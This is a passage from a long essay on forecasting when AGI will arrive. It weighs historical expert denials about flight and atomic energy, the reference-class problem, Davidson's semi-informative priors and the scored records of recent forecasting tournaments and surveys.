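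Yudkowsky describes this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is fair, but the description makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. Fermi gave the same probability as researcher B, and Rabi responded as the minister should. Fermi took the possibility seriously enough to test it. In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, Anderson describes working with him as a graduate student at Columbia University. Fermi raised the possibility of extra neutrons at a meeting in Washington on 26 January, and three days later he was back in New York with a list of experiments. Within two months of hearing about fission, his group had evidence of the neutrons. In December 1942 his team produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. That one outcome doesn't show that his 10% estimate was bad.

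Szilard is a better example of how little warning there can be. He had been looking since 1933 for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, and had tried beryllium and indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the idea because he couldn't make the process work. Anderson dates the discovery of fission to the following day. Few people had thought about the problem for longer, and Szilard's dated letter supports the story, whereas the stories about Wright and Fermi depend on memory alone.

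A long estimate can still be reasonable. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need another twenty rolls on average, even just before the roll that lands on 1. But they shouldn't feel sure that the next few rolls will miss. Similarly, suppose that AGI could arrive without warning, that its chance of arriving is the same each year until it does, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2060, 34 years from now. The chance that it arrives in the next four years is then 1 − 2^(−4/34), or about 8%.

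So a researcher who shares C's median and has no idea how AGI will arrive should give a figure close to B's 10%. To defend 1%, C must claim to know something about how it will arrive, for instance that several discoveries are missing and that each will take years.

### Rutherford's moonshine

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, recounts an earlier episode from Szilard's life. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, gave a speech in which he called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. Russell says the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than a day, and he warns against betting that human ingenuity will fail.

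The *Times* report of the speech (quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011) shows that Rutherford was discussing one method, firing protons at atoms. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of expert opinion on atomic energy, explains why he thought it hopeless. Splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, but only one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. With protons of one million electronvolts each, the method would use roughly six million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford was right that it would never be a source of power.

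Badash and colleagues also quote a version of the remark that is limited to present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal", and that version was true. In 1936 Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way to produce slow ones using little energy. The fuller wording suggests that he understood the difference between "no known way" and "no way", which he is famous for confusing.

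"Essentially solved" overstates what Szilard did next. He had the idea of a chain reaction, but he didn't know which element would work, his first guess was wrong, and a working reaction took nine more years. Russell's warning still has some force, because Szilard had the crucial idea soon after the leading authority dismissed the whole prospect. Szilard also kept the idea secret, so most physicists who gave an opinion over the next few years didn't know about it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the date of AGI depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else tends to judge by what they know themselves.

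Other people's doubts had practical effects. Szilard wanted about £2,000 to have all 92 known elements tested. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Uranium was one of the 92, so the search might have found the reaction years earlier, though an earlier atomic bomb could have been a disaster.

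### Elderly scientists

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned stories like these into a law in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist (over thirty, in physics) who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and that one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong.

The history of atomic energy only partly fits this. Robert Millikan, at about sixty, believed that the creator had put "some fool-proof elements" into nature to stop people doing enormous damage. But Oliver Lodge was 68 when he looked forward to atomic power in 1919, Rabi was only 35 when he agreed with Rutherford in 1933, and Szilard was three years older than Fermi.

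Clarke's law also has little to do with timelines, because it concerns claims that something is impossible, and most AI researchers who give late dates accept that AGI is possible. Even the evidence that senior researchers give later dates than their juniors is weak.

### The denials nobody has counted

People remember Rutherford's and Wilbur Wright's predictions because they turned out to be wrong. Correct predictions that something was far off rarely make good stories, and nobody has counted them. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, noting that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

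Badash and colleagues come closest to providing a fair sample of opinions on atomic energy, because they collected them from four decades without looking only for mistakes. Some of these opinions are below.

| Year | Scientist | View of useful atomic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Ernest Rutherford | Not at all promising at present |
| 1922 | Vladimir Vernadsky | Inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century |
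| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane | Will come, but only after travel to the Moon |
| 1934 | Lev Landau | Achievable if a neutron reaction releases more neutrons |
| 1934 | Albert Einstein | Attempts to release it are fruitless |
| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Scientists will learn to cause explosive chain reactions |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr | Seems more remote as knowledge advances |

Of the scientists whose views are reported from 1933 until just before the discovery of fission, roughly eight thought useful atomic energy was out of reach, at least in practice, and five expected it or left it open. Landau even correctly identified the condition it would require. A minister who asked several physicists would probably have heard both views.

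Counting failures can also mislead because anyone who says "not within ten years" every year until the thing happens will be wrong exactly ten times, whether or not they understand the subject. A physicist who predicted every January from 1904 that there would be no nuclear chain reaction within ten years would have been right 29 times, through 1932, before being wrong every year from 1933 to 1942. If experts keep making such predictions, an embarrassing denial shortly before a breakthrough is almost guaranteed, so it is very little evidence of how good their judgment is.

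Wilbur Wright also made a cautious forecast that held up better. In his Paris speech he claimed to have made no predictions since the first flights in 1903, but in a January 1908 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Two years earlier, French rivals had predicted that they would surpass the brothers within three months, and they still hadn't. For those two years, at least, the cautious forecast was the better one. It is hard to say whether it held for the full five. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, but he had gone to see Wilbur fly the previous September, so his success was arguably not independent.

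To make a fair count, historians would have to collect every dated denial by a leading expert that they could find in journals, hearings and newspapers before checking what happened, including denials about technologies that still don't exist. They would decide beforehand who counts as an expert and when a technology counts as having arrived. They would keep each forecast's time limit and any qualification, such as Rutherford's "present knowledge". They would also score optimistic forecasts about the same technologies, to see whether the minister would have done better by listening to the optimists.

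Suppose they found 200 cases in which leading experts had said that a technology would not arrive within four years. C's 1% for AGI would look about right if two of the technologies had arrived in time, and B's 10% would if twenty had. Either record would include a few stories as good as Wilbur Wright's, so the minister can't use such stories to work out which record is true. The stories do show that a breakthrough can come soon after an expert fails to see a way to it, which is enough to refute anyone who gives AGI no chance at all.

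### Smoke in the room

The title of Yudkowsky's essay refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had students complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three ordinary students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38%. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

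The usual explanation is that people hide their alarm, look to one another for guidance, and mistake everyone's calm for a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but nobody looks foolish for responding to it. He predicts that there will be no such alarm for AGI and that every sign before it arrives will be open to dispute, so people who wait for general agreement will wait too long.

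Eight groups make a small sample, and bystanders don't always behave like this. Skeptoid quotes a later study of video recordings from several countries, which found that people usually intervene in real fights and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. But a fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent might be harmless. Disputed evidence about AI seems more like the smoke. The experiment could explain why people who are privately worried do nothing, but it can't show that they are right to worry.

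The AI winters gave researchers their own reasons to fear looking foolish, and most of Martin Ford's interviewees would give a date only anonymously. But if researchers gave late dates mainly to avoid embarrassment, they should give much earlier ones in confidential surveys. In AI Impacts' confidential 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers still put HLMI at around 2060, so most of them apparently believed what they said. They may have absorbed their colleagues' caution over the years, which anonymity would not remove.

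Company leaders have the opposite incentive. A firm that needs billions for data centres benefits if investors think AGI is near, and predicting an early date helps it recruit. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to start such companies, so a leader can have a financial interest in predicting an early date and still believe it. Other groups have incentives too. Academics who work on alternatives to language models gain if language models turn out to be a dead end, and organisations that study AI risk find it easier to raise money when the danger seems close.

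Some evidence could separate incentive from belief. Researchers could ask the same people for named and anonymous forecasts, or check whether people's dates change when they join or leave a company and nothing else has changed. Private actions are informative too, especially those that require a sacrifice. Szilard told a friend in the mid-1930s that he would stay in England until one year before the war and then move to New York. He arrived in America in January 1938, twenty months before the war began, which is strong evidence that he meant his forecast. An executive who predicts AGI in three years but plans the business as if it were thirty years away deserves less trust.

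Rutherford's case shows how hard the separation can be. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin thinks that Rutherford played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 Rutherford privately suggested to a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But he had earlier told an old friend that if atoms could be made to release their energy explosively, it would have happened long ago, and that he slept soundly. He probably doubted that atomic energy was close but was less certain than he sounded.

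### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer, but no longer thought so. In March he had told CBS that his old estimate for general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he didn't have much confidence in it. Bengio told a US Senate committee in July that he and many others used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades.

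Hinton explained his reasons to *MIT Technology Review*. Large language models had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He thought the models might therefore have a better way of learning than the brain does. Identical copies of a model can also share what each has learned almost immediately, which people can't do. Hinton had long assumed that making models more like brains would improve them, but he now doubted it. These are good reasons to expect very capable machines, but they are only indirect evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because holding more facts than a person doesn't show how far a model is from doing everything else people can do.

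Bengio was surprised by how well ChatGPT and GPT-4 handled language, an ability he had expected to take much longer. He thought the main thing still missing was deliberate reasoning, and that researchers might develop it within years. In an August 2023 essay on his website, he also discussed how psychologically hard it is to accept that one's own work could be dangerous. He had heard arguments about the risks years before but had not taken them very seriously.

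Their earlier medians were probably reasonable. Before 2020 no program could hold a sensible conversation on most subjects, and nobody could be sure that larger models would change that. Hinton's earlier range of 20 to 50 years is harder to defend, because it seems to leave little room for anything sooner. Suppose he had given AGI within twenty years a 10% chance and later raised it to 60%. A forecaster with consistent probabilities should expect a rise that large at most one time in six, since 10% divided by 60% is one-sixth. One such revision could be bad luck. If most researchers had to make one, they were probably too confident before, though their revisions are far from independent because they were all reacting to the same few models.

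Both men also seem to have reacted a little late. GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, appeared in 2020, and in April 2022 Google showed a model that could explain jokes, an ability Hinton has said impressed him. A delay of about a year is much smaller than the errors in the famous stories, and it fits Yudkowsky's complaint that people discount early signs until they become hard to ignore.

Commercial incentives don't explain the revisions well. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio was an academic warning against a technology he had helped create. But researchers who change their minds get more attention than those who don't. LeCun saw the same models and still argues that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. It is also too early to tell whether Hinton's new range of 2028 to 2043, or the estimate it replaced, is right.

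## Whether any reference class can settle the question

People who defend late dates for AGI disagree with their critics about which past cases it resembles. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such a question has a correct answer.

### One event, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons is to reach 80. In invented figures, 60% of all men his age reach 80, compared with 35% of those who smoke and 80% of those who run marathons. He belongs to all three classes, so the estimate depends on which one the insurer uses.

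The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For a man who smokes and runs marathons, that rules out "all men" but leaves open whether to use smokers or marathon runners, and there may be too few men who do both to count. AGI is a harder case because it belongs with technologies that a research field set out to build, inventions that changed how most people work, and things that experts wrongly expected within twenty years. The narrowest class, attempts to build AGI, contains only the current attempt, which is unfinished.

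Insurers can choose between reference classes because they make thousands of predictions. If two classes give different answers for many customers, deaths over the next few years will show which answers were closer. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case like the minister's.

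### Why calling it a belief doesn't help

Researcher B might say that 10% is only a degree of belief, so it needs no reference class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that degrees of belief face the problem as well. Philosophers usually treat it as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens within a class, but Hájek finds a version of it in all the main interpretations of probability.

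| Interpretation | What a probability is | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | How often an outcome occurs in a class | The class |
| Classical | The share of equally possible cases | How to divide up the cases |
| Logical | How strongly evidence supports a claim | Which evidence to count, and how to express it |
| Propensity | The tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome | How to describe the set-up |
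| Subjective | A degree of belief | What the belief should answer to |

Some versions of these theories do avoid the problem. A subjectivist can require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, which makes B's 10% and C's 1% equally acceptable. But then the minister has no reason to act on either. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why probability should guide anyone's decisions. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. A doctor who calls a patient's chance of recovery a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about other patients should shape it.

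Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, AGI has one probability of arriving by 2030 given that a field has tried for seventy years and failed, and another given the current rate of spending on computers. The two can differ without contradiction, so there is no puzzle about which is the real one. Hájek concedes that the practical problem of deciding which conditions to use remains. The minister should presumably use everything known about AI today, but no past case matches all of that.

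### Seventy years without success

The most careful attempt to forecast AGI from reference classes is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI by a later date. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

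The simplest version treats each year as a trial with the same chance of success, which nobody knows. The hermit starts with a guess, *f*, for the first year and lowers it after every failure. It helps to define *b* = 1/*f* − 1, which works like a number of imaginary failures before the start. After *k* real failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (*b* + *k*)/(*b* + *k* + 1). To find the chance that *m* more years all fail after *n* have already failed, the hermit multiplies *m* of these fractions together. Nearly everything cancels, leaving (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of at least one success is therefore

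*m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

By the end of 2026, *n* is 70. The table gives the results for the next ten years and for the minister's four.

| First-year chance *f* | AGI by end of 2036 | AGI by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 5.3% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The top row is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It suits someone who knows nothing about the subject. For AGI it is far too optimistic, since it implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months instead of years would raise the 91% to 99%.

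The model also shows how much the long record of failure should count. If *f* is 1/2, seventy failures cut the chance for the next year to 1/72. If *f* is 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370. The failures should therefore greatly lower the estimates of people who expected quick success, but barely change those of people who always expected a long wait. Davidson concluded that the failure up to 2020 could not by itself justify a probability below about 5% for 2036. Anyone who went lower had to believe that, even in 1956, AGI would have looked likely to take several centuries.

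Researcher C could point to the row for 1/300, which gives almost exactly C's 1% by the end of 2030. But the same row gives only 8% by the end of 2060, when C says 50%. In this model, a 50% chance by 2060 implies about 10.5% by 2030, so B's two forecasts are consistent with each other, unlike C's. However, counting from 1956, no value of *f* gives more than about 5.4% by the end of 2030. B would have to start the count much later, for instance in 2000 with *f* at 1/9, and Davidson thinks anything above 1/50 is difficult to justify.

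### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson takes *f* from four reference classes.

| Class | Suggested *f* | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields are trying to build now | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Little |
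| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The class he gives the most weight contains 11 successful efforts in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He chose them because they succeeded, so to compensate he assumes that AGI had only a 25% chance of arriving within its first hundred years, which gives *f* = 1/300. The class of transformative developments has two members, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The class of current projects sets an upper limit, because many fields are trying to build something that would change the world, and if each had a high chance of success, we would expect far more such changes than history has produced.

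The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. That rate describes mathematicians working without AI, so it may be too low for those who now work with it. A forecaster who used it unchanged could make the mistake that critics see in late forecasts of human-level AI.

Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for *f*, with 1/300 as the central estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His shorter account, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, mentions other classes that reviewers suggested, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. The reviewer Hájek and his colleague Jeremy Strasser thought that so many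 judgement calls required a wider range of answers, or perhaps no precise probability at all.

The choice of reference class determines *f*, and *f* determines most of the answer, so the formula doesn't solve the reference-class problem. But two people who disagree can use it to see how much of their disagreement comes from that choice.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI probably offers more chances of success than a year in which fifty do. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, counting a trial first as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and then as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single system. His 2021 estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 were as follows.

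| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The probabilities rise because both inputs have grown unusually fast. The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while Davidson puts the growth of AI research at about 11% a year. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years.

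To include computing power, he has to convert it into an equivalent amount of human research. Better algorithms had cut the computing needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, and from this he guessed that doubling the total research done is worth about five doublings of computing power. Each tenfold increase in the largest training run then counts as about eleven ordinary years. The central figure of 15% also reflects the half weight he gives to starting the count much later than 1956.

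These choices can move the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 across the minister's 3% threshold. With *f* still at 1/300 and the start still at 1956, counting calendar years gives 1.1%, and counting research gives about 2.1%. Counting computing power gives about 4%, if the largest training run is now a thousand times the size of GPT-3's and will grow another hundredfold by the end of 2030. So the minister should fund the 3 billion programme if progress depends mainly on computing power, but not if it depends mainly on time or on people.

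The computing version also requires a forecast of spending. In 2021 Davidson assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive one. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Spending had exceeded the cautious assumption thirteen years early, which favours the higher of Davidson's estimates.

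The estimate also depends on the starting date. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. If every year since then counted equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to about 0.2%, almost regardless of *f*. Davidson replies that there was very little technological progress in ancient times. When he weights each year by progress, economic growth or population, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and his estimate of 4% falls to about 3%.

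Davidson's overall estimate combines the three kinds of trial and allows a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. It comes to an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

### What the hermit doesn't know

Davidson deliberately keeps the hermit from learning what AI can do, because he wants a starting point that people can adjust when they look at the technology itself. He acknowledges that some people consider the missing evidence the most important.

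Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would remain. His method counts the years that produced ChatGPT and the first useful agents only as more years without AGI. Researchers who could see those systems instead brought their date for HLMI forward by 18 years between the 2022 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys.

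Partial progress can also count against an early date. In 2021, Davidson thought his near-term figures were too high, because the best systems were plainly a long way from AGI. He also wouldn't use this method where progress is easy to measure. To predict when chips will hold a given number of transistors, it makes more sense to extend the trend than to count the years in which they didn't. People use the method for AGI because it has no agreed measure of that kind.

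A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of separate attempts. He tested models in which AGI needs several achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed. Requiring two achievements instead of one raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%. Models in which steps have to come in order gave results within a factor of two of the simple model's after about fifty years. But all of these models assume that nobody knows how many steps remain. Someone with good reason to think that several remain should give a much lower figure.

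Hanson, another reviewer, trusted such a simple model more for medians than for the small probabilities of early arrival. That is a serious limitation here, since the minister's decision depends on one of those small probabilities.

### Reference class tennis

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the outside view at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson put the arrivals of farming and industry in one reference class because the world economy grew many times faster after each. If a third such change followed the same pattern, possibly within a century, the economy's doubling time would fall from about fifteen years to a few weeks. Yudkowsky objected that the outside view works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as with student theses. He saw no reason to think that machines able to improve their own design would follow the pattern of farming and industry.

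Yudkowsky also complained that people use the outside view to end arguments. Someone names a class, announces its base rate, and dismisses every detail of the case as the inside view. An opponent can do the same with a different class. People in these debates call this "reference class tennis". Suppose one adviser tells the minister that AGI belongs with the failed AI forecasts of the past. Another answers that it belongs with powered flight and nuclear energy, which well-informed people also doubted. The first brings up fusion power, and the second the rapid spread of the internet. They can continue as long as they can think of examples, because neither has said why one class is a better guide than another.

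Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, thought the term "outside view" had become part of the problem. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The research showing that outside views improve forecasts is mainly about reference classes, so people were using it to justify methods it had never tested. He proposed that everyone drop the term and name the method they were using.

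He also recommended calling a comparison an "analogy" when it rests on few cases or loose similarities, a distinction he credits partly to Yudkowsky. By that standard, much of the case for late dates isn't reference-class forecasting in Flyvbjerg's sense. Tripling a forecast because Simon's overran is an analogy. Hanson's estimate from the pace of AI subfields extends a trend, and quoting a survey's median defers to the people surveyed. Each may be reasonable, but the method's success with railways doesn't support any of them. Nor does it support the critics' stories about Rutherford and the Wright brothers.

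One reader objected to the ban, saying that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Another still found the term useful for distinguishing arguments from patterns from arguments about how things work. Kokotajlo thought asking for the meaning was sensible but stood by the ban. Either approach would work for the minister, since both would make an adviser list the actual cases.

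### Choosing a class

An adviser should choose a reference class before knowing what base rate it will give. Otherwise the adviser can easily keep looking until a class supports the answer they already had. Choosing this way is difficult with AGI, because everyone in the debate knows roughly how the familiar examples turned out. As a partial remedy, Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and seeing how well his method would have predicted them. A researcher could compile the list from old magazines without checking which technologies had arrived.

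The members of a reference class should also resemble AGI in whatever caused them to succeed or fail. Rail projects go over budget partly because planners leave mishaps out of their estimates, and the planners of the next railway will probably do the same. It is much less clear that whatever made Simon's and Minsky's predictions fail is still holding AI back. Their failed predictions may be better evidence of how people make forecasts than of how long AGI will take.

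A reference class has to be large enough to distinguish between the probabilities under dispute. Suppose the minister found a set of similar technologies and counted how many had arrived within four years of some chosen date. Even if none had, the set would need 32 cases to favour C's 1% over B's 10% by 20 to 1. Davidson's best class has 11 members, all of them successes, and his class of transformative developments has two. A forecaster can always add cases by broadening the class, but the new ones will usually resemble AGI less.

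Finally, the minister should check what each rival class implies for the decision, because classes that disagree sometimes support the same choice. The smaller programme, which spends 0.3 billion now and waits for a warning, is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is above about 0.6%. If *f* is 1/300, the chance is high enough whether the minister counts years, research or computing power. If *f* is 1/1000 and the minister counts only years, the chance is 0.4%, which is too low. The full 3 billion programme is worthwhile only if the minister counts computing power, so the minister would need better evidence about AI itself before paying for it.

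## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with events

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast's deadline passes. But forecasters also predict smaller things, such as test scores, company revenues and solutions to famous mathematics problems, and many of those predictions have reached their deadlines since 2022. Cautious forecasters' late dates for AGI deserve less trust if they have nearly always expected too little from AI. If they had erred about equally in both directions, their record would give no reason to adjust those dates.

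### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor took their evidence of disagreement about extinction from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what AI later achieved.

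| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Better language models produced all four results, so the results aren't independent evidence. If the questions had been independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a 0.2% chance of all four results happening, and the superforecasters' a 0.003% chance. If the questions had been so closely linked that the least likely result guaranteed the others, the chances would be 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The results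 therefore favour the experts over the superforecasters by somewhere between 4 to 1 and 65 to 1.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, has suggested a reason in an account quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. He recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Critics accuse cautious AI researchers of the same mistake. McCluskey was arguing against these superforecasters at the time, so his account may not be impartial. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. The experts' better results may therefore be weak evidence about AI researchers.

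The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate.

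Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't outperform extending the trend. This is a problem for anyone forecasting AGI, because there is no agreed trend to extend.

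Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, which is close to the disagreement between researchers B and C. A minister who trusted both groups equally would average the two and get 5%. If the minister favored the experts at odds of 4 to 1 because of their better record on AI, the figure would rise to 7.4%. At 65 to 1, it would be 8.9%.

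There are reasons to doubt that adjustment. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 short-term questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. The gap between the groups has also closed since 2022, and in LEAP's 2026 survey the superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts. But the minister doesn't need the adjustment, because the simple average of 5% is above the 3% at which the full programme is worth its cost.

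### Mathematics

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, with events. One forecast was about problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous unsolved questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians had solved one by mid-2025. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

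LEAP's panellists answered a similar question in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2030. For 2040 the median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. The forecasting site Metaculus asked when an AI "operating independently" would solve one, and the median date among 17 forecasters was December 2035 (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024).

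AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at the company directed 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model, and that the agents took about 88 hours. It also reports that the result has passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof.

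A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to produce a 17-million-line proof in Lean, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The proof surprised mathematicians as much as forecasters. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford had not expected to see even that version proved in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

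If the chance of a solution were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of one by September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The panel's 20% chance of a solution by 2030 would imply about 5%. The forecasts missed badly, but events with a 5% chance do happen. The second solution doesn't double the evidence against the forecasts, because the same wave of models produced both solutions within eleven weeks.

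Some of the panel's caution may have come from the rules for resolving LEAP's question. It resolves only when the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution, and the institute requires publication and then a wait of at least two years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that seven years passed between publication of the first solution to a Millennium problem and the Clay institute's confirmation. A panellist who knew the rule would have treated the end of 2028 as the real deadline for the 2030 forecast. Adjusting for this raises the 5% to about 7%.

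The LEAP question may stay open for years. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to do such work.

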